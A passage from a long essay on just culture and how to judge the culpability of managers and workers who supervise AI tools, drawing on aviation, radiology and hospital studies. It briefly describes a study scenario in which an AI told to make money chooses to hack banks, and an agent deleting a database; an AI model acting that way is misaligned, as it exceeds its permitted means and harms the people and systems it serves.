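
### Testing the managers

Nothing in Reason's tree limits it to front-line staff, and setting an impossible target can be an unsafe act. Managers may resist this. Crootof and colleagues quote a passage from *Behind Human Error* in which managers are told that the organisation was at fault and protest that they never entered the wrong numbers. The reply is that they created the poor conditions in which somebody else entered them.

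Suppose a hospital manager expects each radiologist to read 120 scans with an AI tool in an eight-hour shift, which allows four minutes a scan. Suppose also that a pilot study found that radiologists catch 95% of the tool's errors when they have six minutes a scan and 92% when they have four. If the tool makes 200 errors a year, the manager's target raises the expected number of missed errors from 10 to 16 a year.

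| Why the manager allowed four minutes | Category |
|---|---|
| The manager meant to allow six, but a spreadsheet contained a mistake | Human error |
| The manager believed the vendor's claim that four minutes was safe and never asked about the pilot | At-risk behaviour |
| The manager read the pilot, knew that patients would be harmed without good reason, and kept the target to earn a bonus | Reckless conduct |
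| The manager read the pilot and asked for more radiologists, but the board refused | System-induced; test the board's decision next |

Nobody can say which of the 16 missed errors the target caused. Investigators who start from one patient's missed cancer will therefore tend to focus on the radiologist and overlook the manager. The assessor should judge the manager's decision by the risk it created and what the manager knew, whether or not it caused that miss.

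The manager may also have had a good reason. At six minutes a scan, each radiologist could read only 80 scans in a shift, and 40 patients would wait longer, some of them with cancer. If the manager compared these delays with the extra missed errors and reasonably concluded that the delays were worse, the decision was justified. It would then be unfair to discipline a radiologist for one of the extra misses, because the hospital had accepted them.

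The four conditions apply to managers too. A manager may never have received the pilot results or may have no control over the budget. Managers usually have more time to make decisions than the people they supervise, since a staffing plan takes weeks and reading a scan takes minutes. Investigators should follow the decision upwards until they reach someone who had the information and authority to choose differently. *Unsafe at any AUC* advises assuming that people who operate *and manage* systems generally act in good faith, so most managers should get the same support or coaching as anyone else who made an honest mistake.

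Developers' decisions can call for a harsher response. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing considered but rejected a warning light that would have alerted pilots to a failure of the automated system involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, Boeing first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found that the company had knowingly misled the US regulator about the system, so pilots' training materials lacked adequate information. *Unsafe at any AUC* attributes much of this to business pressure. Deliberately withholding safety information goes well beyond at-risk behaviour, and it deprived the pilots of information and skill.

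Investigators who look higher in the organization can still blame the wrong person. US prosecutors charged one of Boeing's former technical pilots with fraud over the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A company can turn a middle-ranking office employee into a moral crumple zone by letting that person take the blame for its executives.

A manager who set the target should not decide whether the radiologist was careless, because finding the radiologist culpable protects the manager. The NHS's *Being fair tool* requires two people from different teams to carry out the test, but both work for the hospital. When staffing or targets may have contributed to the incident, at least one assessor should come from outside the manager's chain of command and be able to demand the pilot results, the staffing requests and the board's replies.

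## How consistently people judge culpability

An assessor from outside the manager's chain of command makes a difference only if people would judge the same facts differently. Experiments suggest they often do. People also judge the same conduct more harshly when it turns out badly, and they are reluctant to excuse someone who was supervising a machine.

### Dekker's critique

Writers on just culture usually call for a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2009), Sidney Dekker objects that this assumes some acts are culpable in themselves, whatever the context and whoever describes them. He argues instead that people make an act culpable afterwards, by settling on one of several descriptions that would fit it.

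Dekker gives the example of a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after operations. Prosecutors charged the surgeon with manslaughter, and a professional college found that the surgeon had managed seven cases incompetently. But the surgeon testified that there were no regular junior staff, so medical students helped with operations instead. The deaths could count as a crime, as a failure to check the skills of doctors arriving from abroad, or as a failure to staff an operating theatre, and each description leads to a different remedy.

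Dekker argues that a decision tree does not remove this choice, because its questions require further judgments. Calling it a "violation" when a worker adapts a procedure implies that the rule was right and the worker wrong, although people constantly adapt written procedures to get work done. Training may look deficient from one angle and above the industry's standard from another. The critical question is therefore who has the power to make these judgments, not where the written line is.

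People who supervise AI systems are particularly exposed to this problem. If an engineer let an agent delete a database, an assessor could accurately say that the engineer "authorised the deletion" or that they "answered the sixtieth prompt of the session". Assessors who start from different descriptions will probably ask different questions.

Still, several descriptions of an act can be accurate without being equally relevant to blame. The New Zealand hospital may have understaffed its operating theatre, and the surgeon may also have been incompetent. Some facts also stay the same no matter who describes the event, such as the television show playing on Rafaela Vasquez's account during her last trip. Dekker accepts that negligence can be judged, and the practical conclusion requires only the weaker claim that the written questions leave so much room for judgment that the verdict often depends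 on who judges.

People sometimes misjudge culpability because they lack facts. Cromie describes the 2013 rail crash at Santiago de Compostela in Spain, where a train approached a curve at twice the speed limit. The driver had been on his mobile phone and had reportedly boasted about the speeds he reached. Four days later he faced 79 counts of homicide. But the speeds he had boasted of were normal and permitted on high-speed sections, and the calls came from the railway's inspector. The train travelled more than 5.5 km during the last call. The company responsible for the track had not installed technology to limit the train's speed, and its safety director was not charged until 2017. A good culpability test would have prompted someone to ask about all of this, so the case supports asking careful questions as much as it supports Dekker's view.

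### Choosing the judge

Dekker compares several people who could draw the line when a case might lead to prosecution.

| Who decides | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prosecutor and court | Independent of the employer | May misjudge unfamiliar work, and the threat of prosecution discourages openness |
| A judge who screens cases before prosecution | Can weigh the interests of the industry and others | Works only if those interests have fair representation |
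| A prosecutor based in the regulator | Understands the work | The regulator may have contributed to the accident and prefer to blame an individual |
| A professional disciplinary board | Knows the profession's standards | May sacrifice one member to protect the profession |

Many AI supervisors have no professional board to turn to, so their employer will usually be the judge.

In a hospital, the judge's rank can matter. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker cites research by Terry von Thaden in which doctors typically found the outcomes of just culture procedures just, while nurses typically found them unjust. Dekker has also seen nurses threaten to report doctors who would not do what they wanted, so people lower in the hierarchy can misuse the system too. The proposed remedy is to draw the panel from different levels of the hierarchy, so that a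 panel judging a surgeon, for example, includes a theatre nurse.

By the same reasoning, a panel judging a nurse who approved a chatbot's wrong dose should include another nurse who uses the chatbot on a busy ward, and should not consist mainly of the people who bought the chatbot.

### The case for a written test

Robert Wachter, the physician who interviewed Dekker for PSNet, pointed out that hospitals still have to decide what to do about a surgeon who refuses to use a checklist, or a nurse who keeps "forgetting" to wash their hands. Dekker would consider punishment only after ruling out every reasonable explanation in the system, because otherwise managers too easily say that they have done their part. Wachter replied that workers can also too easily blame an imperfect system, for example by objecting to the colour of the soap.

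The best argument for a written test is that managers who have no test can call conduct unacceptable without explaining why. Under Reason's tree, a manager who wants to treat a broken rule as a possible reckless violation must claim that the rule was workable. The employee can then show that it was not, and someone hearing an appeal can see where the two sides disagree. *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* similarly argues for structured review, so that verdicts do not depend on intuition, hierarchy, emotion or the severity of the outcome.

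This reply is compatible with most of what Dekker recommends. A representative panel with no agreed questions could be as arbitrary as a single manager, and good questions can't help much if the manager who set the targets answers them all. But a written rule can still be unfair. Parkland Hospital's points for medication errors were written down and easy to apply consistently, and a conscientious nurse could still lose their job under them. How much the usual categories restrain people depends on whether people apply them the same way.

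### Classifying the same behaviour

Susana Lorenzo and colleagues tested this in Spain and published the results in October 2026 as *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*. They made seven short animated films of incidents in surgeries, hospitals and nursing homes. The 449 participants included doctors, nurses, managers, journalists and representatives of patients' associations. Each person watched two films, read definitions of the three categories, and classified each behaviour as honest error, at-risk or reckless before any group discussion.

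The researchers compared the answers with a reference classification they had fixed beforehand. Participants agreed with it in 48.4% of 2,610 judgments.

| Reference classification | Participants said honest error | Participants said at-risk | Participants said reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | **48.3%** | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| At-risk | 24.2% | **46.0%** | 29.8% |
| Reckless | 9.0% | 23.6% | **67.4%** |

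If people had assigned the same mix of verdicts at random, they would have matched the reference about 37% of the time. Watching the film and knowing the definitions therefore improved agreement by only about 12 percentage points.

Verdicts of recklessness were less reliable than the 67.4% for reckless conduct suggests. Participants called behaviour reckless 677 times, but only 120 of those verdicts matched the reference. In the other 82%, the researchers considered the conduct at-risk behaviour or honest error. An employee whom these participants judged reckless would usually have had grounds to appeal.

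But the reference is itself a judgement, not a correct answer. It began with the opinion of the professional who had supplied each incident. The researchers then compared this with the views of 60 healthcare professionals in a pilot and settled disagreements among themselves. They also chose behaviours near the boundaries between categories, so agreement would probably be higher across ordinary incidents. They left out fatal outcomes to keep the severity of harm from influencing people, so the results may not apply to the cases where employers and prosecutors are under the most pressure to blame someone.

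Limited knowledge of healthcare does not seem to explain the disagreement. Community and public representatives called behaviour reckless more often than managers did (29.8% versus 23.0%), but the groups had watched different films. The differences between groups in agreement with the reference disappeared once Lorenzo and colleagues compared groups with overlapping films and allowed for which film people had seen. People with more years of professional experience were no closer to the reference either.

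Some participants could not choose a category. When shown the film of a primary care consultation, about half of the primary care professionals gave no usable answer for three behaviours, such as prescribing again without looking at the patient's history. These behaviours resemble the failures of AI supervisors, who also tend to get into trouble for not checking something.

In their explanations, participants tended to excuse a slip made under pressure but to call a skipped safeguard at-risk behaviour. In one nursing home film, most classed preparing the wrong medicine as honest error, while 72.9% classed giving it to the wrong resident as at-risk. A person supervising an AI system is a safeguard, so almost anything they miss can look like a skipped check, even if they checked and saw nothing wrong.

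Lorenzo and colleagues tested the categories rather than a full decision tree. Participants had no substitution test to apply and could not ask how colleagues normally worked. More questions might have led them to agree more or given them more to disagree about. The researchers recommend testing whether training and decision tools help.

Cromie and Bott gave aircraft maintenance staff cases like that of the technician with the unapproved tool and found a similar pattern. According to Cromie, the staff reasoned broadly in line with just culture, but North Americans were more punitive than Europeans, newer employees more than longer-serving ones, and operational staff more than managers. Severity also varied between sites, so how harshly the technician was judged could depend partly on where he worked. Cromie gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

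Operational staff judge more severely, which is surprising because Reason and Dekker both want peers to have a say. Peers know the work better than managers do, but that doesn't necessarily make them lenient. They may have worked hard to follow the rule that the accused person broke, or they may have to keep working with that person.

### Blaming the driver of an automated car

People judging someone who supervised a machine seem to give little weight to whether that person could have intervened. In an online experiment, 250 people each read one of five accounts of a crash in a partly automated car. The car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly needed the driver to take over, which the driver failed to do. Depending on the account, the driver had been either attentive or distracted for seconds or minutes, by the entertainment system or by a wandering mind.

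Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take control, but still blamed them about 10 points more, on a 100-point scale, than an attentive driver. They did not treat the reduced ability to intervene as a reason for less blame, and they did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as those who had chosen to use the entertainment system.

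This is a problem for any test that treats mind-wandering as human error and deliberate distraction as something worse. The distinction is sound, but an assessor should not expect a jury, a newspaper or a bereaved family to make it unprompted. Many participants reasoned that the driver had agreed to stay alert by using the car, and few mentioned how hard it is to stay alert.

Only about 50 people read each account, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of distraction. Participants also answered questions about "responsibility" in a broad sense, which covers legal, causal and moral responsibility as well as the duties of a role. Someone could sensibly say the driver was responsible for the car without thinking the driver deserved punishment.

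In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about cars with a main driver and a standby driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. If the main driver was on a safe course and the standby wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the standby, whether human or machine. But if the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the standby failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of the first two experiments.

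People also blamed a machine driver less for the same mistake when its standby was a person. After the machine hit someone, its average blame rating was 57 with a human standby and 68 with another machine as standby. This experimental result supports Elish's moral crumple zone, at least among people reading about imaginary crashes. The effect varies a good deal, though. In three further experiments by Awad and colleagues, people still blamed the human more, but by only about 3 to 11 points.

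People may judge supervisors of AI agents differently from standby drivers. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered cases where one party, a human or an AI, told the other to make money, and the other decided to do it by hacking banks. They put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. An engineer whose agent runs a destructive command has not run it personally, so people might blame the engineer less than they would a standby driver. It is less clear how they would judge an engineer who clicked "approve".

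Supervisors themselves seem to care more about whether they had a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one. In the last situation, every available action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. Having two, four or six made no significant difference.

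These results do not contradict the driving experiment, because having one button is different from having a wandering mind. But they suggest that a supervisor and an outside judge may disagree in good faith because the supervisor is thinking about what they could have done and the judge about what the job required.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a missed brain bleed.

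| What the jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The extra blame when the AI found the bleed has some justification. A correct warning gives the radiologist a reason to look again, so one who dismisses it may be more at fault than one who got no warning. How much more at fault depends on how often the tool gives false alarms.

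The cases where the AI also missed the bleed are more like a supervisor failing to catch an AI's error. In those cases, one statistic about the tool changed the verdict by about 17 percentage points. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. But jurors should also consider how high the error rate is, since that affects whether it was reasonable to rely on an all-clear.

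In a 2026 follow-up, the same team kept the missed bleed and the AI's correct warning but changed how the radiologist worked. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of 282 mock jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. Only 53% found a breach when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times, but jurors seem to have given credit for the extra care. AJMC (2026) noted that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

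Verdicts like these may change how radiologists work. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from doing so, and that patients then face follow-up tests and anxiety as a result. A radiologist who always agrees with the tool also can't catch its errors.

### Following or rejecting AI advice

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment that comes closer to a culpability test. It repeats a March 2020 survey from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, in which Americans read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose. The 2026 experiment used new American participants and added German laypeople and doctors. The patient was harmed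 in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners *could* have made the same decision, which is close to Reason's version of the substitution test.

| The doctor | US laypeople | German laypeople | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
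| Accepted advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Rejected advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

The Americans rated a doctor's decision to give a non-standard dose 4.7 when the AI had advised the standard dose and 5.2 when the AI had recommended the non-standard one. The German doctors, in the role of court experts, rated it 5.3 and 6.1 respectively. Doctors who gave a non-standard dose were therefore judged somewhat less harshly if they had followed the AI, and no group rated accepting non-standard advice significantly worse than rejecting it. On this evidence, Franchina's air traffic controller, who can be at fault either way, might be safer following the machine.

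The ratings depended about as much on who gave them as on what the doctor had done. The German doctors rated every decision about 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than German laypeople did. Within each group, the highest- and lowest-rated decisions were about 0.5 to 0.8 points apart. This is some of the best evidence for Dekker's practical conclusion, because everyone answered the same written question. It does not show whether the doctors were too generous to a colleague or the laypeople too demanding.

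### Hindsight and outcome bias

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened. Radiology is a clear example because a court can display the scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, even jurors can see it, and it is then hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. An investigator who opens an AI agent's log already knowing which command deleted the data is in the same position as those jurors.

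Outcome bias means judging the same conduct more harshly because its result was worse. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people accounts of three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. The researchers kept the events the same but varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died.

On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings of the staff's responsibility rose slightly, from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The rater's background made a bigger difference, with members of the public averaging 3.67 and safety experts with a clinical background 2.82. The outcome had a clearer effect on punishment than on ratings of responsibility.

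| Group | Chose a punitive recommendation after little or no harm | After a death |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25.0% | 34.0% |
| Healthcare staff | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Safety experts | 14.6% | 24.4% |

There were only 41 experts, so their increase amounts to four people, but expertise evidently did not make them immune. Participants also rated the incidents as highly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, whatever the outcome. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight may explain this, although they did not test for it.

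*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found outcome bias in a case involving AI. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. She waited eight hours, then either received medication or died. Participants blamed the hospital, the developer and the AI more if she died, and the effect was largest for the hospital. Whether the AI had explained its decision made little difference by itself, so a hospital cannot rely on explanations to direct blame to the party at fault. Participants judged an institution, though, and might judge an individual supervisor differently.

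An outcome can still be legitimate evidence. Suppose 10% of reviewers skim and miss 20% of an AI system's errors, while the rest read carefully and miss 5%. If you know only that a reviewer missed an error, the chance that they skim rises from 10% to about 31%. The miss is a reason to look into how they work, though they are still probably careful. Whether the patient then died is not further evidence about the reviewer if that depended on the illness and not on how the reviewer read the scan.

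Outcomes also affect who faces a test. Participants in the experiment by Lea and colleagues thought an investigation was more important when the patient had died. If employers think the same way, a supervisor who skims for a year without causing harm may never be assessed, while a careful one whose single miss happens to cause harm will be.

Warning assessors about bias is unlikely to be enough. Lea and colleagues list strategies that need more testing, including training investigators, initially hiding the patient's outcome from them, and having someone else check their conclusions. A hospital could give two reviewers the records up to the moment when the radiologist signed the report, mixed with records of cases that ended well. The reviewers would write down their verdicts before learning what happened. This is hard in a small department where everyone has heard about the death, so one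 of the reviewers may have to come from another hospital. It is also unclear whether working in a team reduces these biases or reinforces them.

The experiments with mock jurors show that extra facts can make people less inclined to blame, but this does not necessarily make their judgments more accurate. A good remedy should make verdicts on the same conduct more consistent across outcomes, while still identifying supervisors who never looked at the AI's work.

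### Restorative just culture

Dekker and other critics would rather change the questions than refine the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Restorative just culture bases the whole response on the three questions about hurt, needs and responsibility that NHS managers consider before using the *Being fair tool*, rather than on which rule someone broke. *Restorative Just Culture* (Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker, 2024) describes a process in which the people involved disclose what happened, express remorse and put things right. The people harmed can include the employee, known in the literature as the "second victim".

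People can still be held accountable. Dekker distinguishes looking backwards to find someone to punish from looking forwards to decide who must fix the problem. In one of his examples, an anaesthetist picked up a second dose of a paralysing drug instead of the drug that reverses it, because the vials lay side by side with matching yellow labels and caps. Nobody was harmed. When the anaesthetist told colleagues, they said the same thing had happened to them, but none had spoken up before. Giving that account was a form of accountability, and it exposed a danger that might have remained if the anaesthetist had instead received a private warning letter.

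The approach can work inside a team. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe a case in which a Dutch military pilot's decisions made the commanding officer doubt the pilot's abilities. After hearing the pilot's explanation, the officer gave no official warning, but the pilot's colleagues gossiped for months. The officer then cancelled all flights and brought the squadron together. The pilot expressed remorse and promised to do everything possible to keep people on board safe, and the squadron responded with understanding.

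It also suits some AI failures. If a radiologist and an AI tool both miss a cancer, the patient may need treatment, an explanation and assurance that it will not happen to someone else. The hospital can provide the treatment, the developer can explain how the tool fails, and a manager can allow more time for each scan. They can do all of this before anyone decides whether the radiologist was careless.

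Serious harm makes the process harder. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues found that attention from the media, regulators or courts makes leaders uneasy about responding restoratively. Many organisations also expect leaders to be decisive, which in practice often means punishing someone, so a restorative response can put a manager's career at risk. The findings come from seven cases in which two of the researchers had observed or facilitated the process, so the study is exploratory.

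An employer also cannot guarantee that people will face no consequences for describing their mistakes. A European airline invites crews to replay unusual flights and promises that no other safety or disciplinary investigation will begin. Such a promise might not bind a prosecutor after a death. A lawyer would reasonably advise a supervisor in Vasquez's position not to describe her mistakes to the victim's family while she might face charges.

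Sometimes one of the parties will not or cannot take part. After an infant died following surgery, the parents were dissatisfied with the hospital's explanations and threatened to sue. The hospital offered them a conversation with a retired surgeon who had no connection to it, which gave them answers and helped them accept what had happened. But the parents did not hear from the team that had treated their child, and the team had no part in repairing the relationship. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues acknowledge that restorative processes usually involve the team.

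After an AI failure, the developer may well be absent from the restorative meeting. It might be a large company in another country, with lawyers who advise it to say nothing. A radiologist who meets the family without the developer may end up apologising for a tool they neither chose nor understood, so the meeting can itself create a moral crumple zone. Someone also has to decide whom to invite and whose needs come first, so Dekker's question about who holds the power applies too.

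A restorative process also doesn't resolve the hardest cases, such as a supervisor who knowingly approves every output unread, refuses to discuss it, and intends to continue. The employer can meet the patient's needs without the supervisor's help, but it still has to decide whether to let that person supervise the next shift.

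## Effects on incident reporting

When a supervisor skims an AI system's output or almost approves a bad result, often nobody else knows. Supporters of just culture expect supervisors to report more of these lapses if they do not fear punishment. If that expectation is wrong, a culpability test may still be fairer than a manager's intuition, but an employer could not expect it to increase reporting. The best evidence on this comes from air traffic control and hospitals, not from people who supervise AI.

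### Denmark before and after 2001

In 2000, the chairman of Denmark's air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television that fear of sanctions was stopping controllers from reporting incidents. Some aircraft were coming closer together than the rules allowed, and controllers who were partly at fault did not report it, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Parliament changed the law the following year.

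The new law required pilots, controllers and mechanics to report safety occurrences, and they faced a fine if they did not. It also made it an offence to breach the guarantee of confidentiality. Nobody could prosecute or discipline people on the basis of their own reports, provided that they reported within 72 hours and the event did not involve an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence.

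Denmark described the results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation organisation. Reports about flights rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds, about a quarter of which concerned air traffic control. A 2004 guide to just culture by GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, gave a larger increase for Danish controllers, who filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after.

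Only 40 to 50 of those 980 reports concerned aircraft that came too close together, compared with 15 the year before. The regulator had given controllers a list of events they must report, including equipment failures and deviations from procedure, and much of the 65-fold increase probably came from this list. The threefold rise in reports of aircraft coming too close is better evidence of candour, because it compares the same kind of event in both years.

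The earlier figures were also unusually low. Henning Christensen (2007), the Danish regulator's director of quality and analysis, said in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that freedom of information law had forced the regulator to disclose report contents in 1997. By 1998, the number of reports had halved from its 1996 level. If there were 100 flight reports in 1996 and 50 a year from 1998 until the new law, a 75% rise would bring the annual total to about 88, still below the 1996 level. On these assumptions, the reform mostly restored reporting that the disclosure had discouraged.

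The Danish figures do not isolate the effect of a culpability test. The law protected everyone who reported, with a few exceptions, without relying on a series of questions about culpability. It also combined this immunity with confidentiality and a duty to report. Naviair, the air traffic control provider, wrote to every controller, held briefings, introduced electronic reporting and set up a new investigation department. Controllers received feedback on their own reports and attended safety briefings twice a year. An employer that adopts Reason's decision tree but lets managers read every report would therefore be doing very little of what Denmark did.

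There is some evidence that the reports made flying safer. They revealed many cases in which an aircraft might have entered a runway without permission, so the regulator ran a campaign in autumn 2002. It traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Runway incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The fall was probably real, because reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, which makes a general collapse in reporting unlikely. However, there was no comparison group to show how much of the fall was due to the campaign.

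### The Dutch prosecution

In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. Prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them guilty but imposed no punishment, and it accepted that working conditions in the tower had not been ideal.

Julian Moxon reported in *Flight International* that EUROCONTROL claimed the prosecution had halved the number of incident reports from Dutch controllers. The head of the Dutch air traffic control provider said, "We are still suffering because of it." Both organisations wanted legal protection for controllers, so they had an interest in the claim.

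Some independent evidence supports this. *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a Lund University thesis, shows a dip in controllers' reports of both severe and less severe incidents in 2001. Houtman attributes the dip to the sentencing but dates the final verdict to November 2002, so only an earlier stage of the case could have caused it.

Dutch pilots did not react the same way. Two airlines told Houtman that reporting had not fallen after accidents that led to judicial investigations, one of which ended in a prosecution. One airline had been running a campaign to increase reporting, which may have hidden an effect. Houtman suggests that news of a prosecution might affect controllers more because they meet many colleagues on each shift, while a pilot works with the same colleague throughout.

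Controllers and pilots also told Houtman about other reasons for not reporting incidents, such as shame and the effort involved. They seldom mentioned fear of prosecution first. Removing the threat of punishment may therefore do little to increase reporting if a report takes half an hour to write and nobody replies.

The Dutch case suggests that a criminal trial can discourage reporting, but it does not show how people respond to their employer's culpability test. A hospital could treat its staff fairly and still receive fewer reports because a prosecutor charged a nurse elsewhere.

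### More candour or more incidents?

An increase in reports is often a healthy sign, and GAIN Working Group E recommends always treating it as one. But the number of reports depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. If incidents fall from 1,000 to 800 while the share reported rises from 10% to 30%, reports rise from 100 to 240 even though the work has become safer. If incidents double and the share reported stays the same, reports also double.

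Auditors tried to separate these explanations in the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013). Recorded errors by US air traffic controllers had risen by 53% between the 2009 and 2010 financial years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attributed this mainly to better reporting, partly through a voluntary programme that did not punish controllers for what they disclosed.

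The auditors looked at the centres that guide high-altitude flights, where recorded errors had also risen, by 39%. Greater willingness to report errors could not easily explain this rise, because an automated system had detected errors there for years. The auditors also found that the FAA had begun counting 147 landings in southern California as errors after it withdrew permission for aircraft to land so close together. Their figures allow a rough comparison with the FAA's other facilities.

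| Facilities | Errors in 2009 | Errors in 2010 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres with automatic detection | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | 59% |
| All other facilities, without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |

Excluding the landings, recorded errors rose almost as fast at facilities where a machine detected them as at other facilities. If risk changed by the same amount at both kinds of facility, greater willingness to report explains very little of the increase in the official count. That is a large assumption, because guiding aircraft at high altitude differs from guiding them to a runway.

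But the voluntary programme did give managers information they would otherwise have lacked. About half of its reports of safety events described something missing from the FAA's quality database. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) adds that officials at NASA's confidential reporting scheme, which received copies, found that controllers' reports had become more candid and detailed. A programme can therefore be worthwhile even if it barely changes the official error count.

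Employers of AI supervisors can make a similar comparison if they can detect failures without relying on the supervisors. For example, a hospital could have specialists recheck a random sample of scans each month. If the specialists find as many errors as last year but the number radiologists report has doubled, the radiologists have probably become more candid. If both numbers have doubled, the AI tool may have become worse.

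Europe's experience suggests that a legal duty can increase reporting even when the protection is incomplete. Five years after the EU's 2014 regulation took effect, a European Commission review found that people were submitting more reports, but that countries were having trouble with the just culture provisions. It identified 11 member states that had not designated a body to enforce them. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) interviewed 13 airline captains for another Lund thesis and concluded that just culture had not yet reached its full potential for reporting, although the captains generally approved of it.

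### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals offer a more direct comparison, because some adopted just culture and others did not. *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety* (Edwards, 2018) surveyed 270 US hospitals and compared their answers with public quality ratings and a national survey of hospital staff. Of these hospitals, 211 said they had adopted just culture, but their quality ratings were not better than those of the other hospitals by a statistically significant margin.

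The staff survey also showed that blame was still common long after most hospitals had announced that they were moving away from it. Just over half of staff felt that their mistakes were held against them, and managers rated their hospitals' response to error about 20% more favourably than staff did (Physician's Weekly, 2018). According to a US government summary, Edwards found no improvement in how punitive hospitals were, while Physician's Weekly reports modest gains since 2007.

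Edwards also asked how hospitals found cases for doctors to review. Self-reporting was one of the three main sources in only 25 hospitals, and these were no more likely than the others to have adopted just culture. This finding is relevant to candour, but it covers only cases that other doctors reviewed, not all incident reports.

The study is good evidence that adopting just culture in name is not enough. It is weaker evidence about just culture done well, because hospitals counted as adopters if their survey respondent said so, and only 59 other hospitals were available for comparison. Peer review was somewhat better in the 33 hospitals whose respondent reported that just culture had a strongly positive effect. Those hospitals may have made real changes, or respondents who liked just culture may also have rated peer review favourably.

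In *Just culture in healthcare settings*, McKay, Innes and Hope (2025) reviewed 23 studies, with a focus on mental health care, and linked just culture programmes to more incident reports and fewer adverse events. The programmes also involved committed leaders, staff training and new reporting systems, any of which might explain the gains. The studies did not define or measure just culture consistently, so their results are hard to combine.

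Reporting and harm need separate measurements. A hospital that counts adverse events by counting incident reports cannot show that reporting rose while harm fell, because both figures come from the same forms. It needs another source of data on harm, such as a review of randomly chosen patient records.

Mersey Care, an NHS mental health and community trust in north-west England, introduced a restorative programme in 2016. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues evaluated it in 2019 and found that staff reported more adverse events afterwards, while suspensions and dismissals fell. But they had no similar trust to compare it with, and Mersey Care took over other services during those years, which would change the number of incidents to report. The evaluators included two of the trust's executives and Sidney Dekker, a leading advocate of the approach. The fall in suspensions is probably the more reliable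 result, since managers decide whom to suspend and had set out to do it less.

There is little direct evidence on whether an employer's response to an incident affects later reporting. The review *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, September 2026) found 44 quantitative studies of healthcare staff who had been involved in an incident. Forty measured the staff's distress or recovery, and one measured whether they disclosed what had happened. None followed staff over time to see whether a better response made them more likely to report incidents or speak up.

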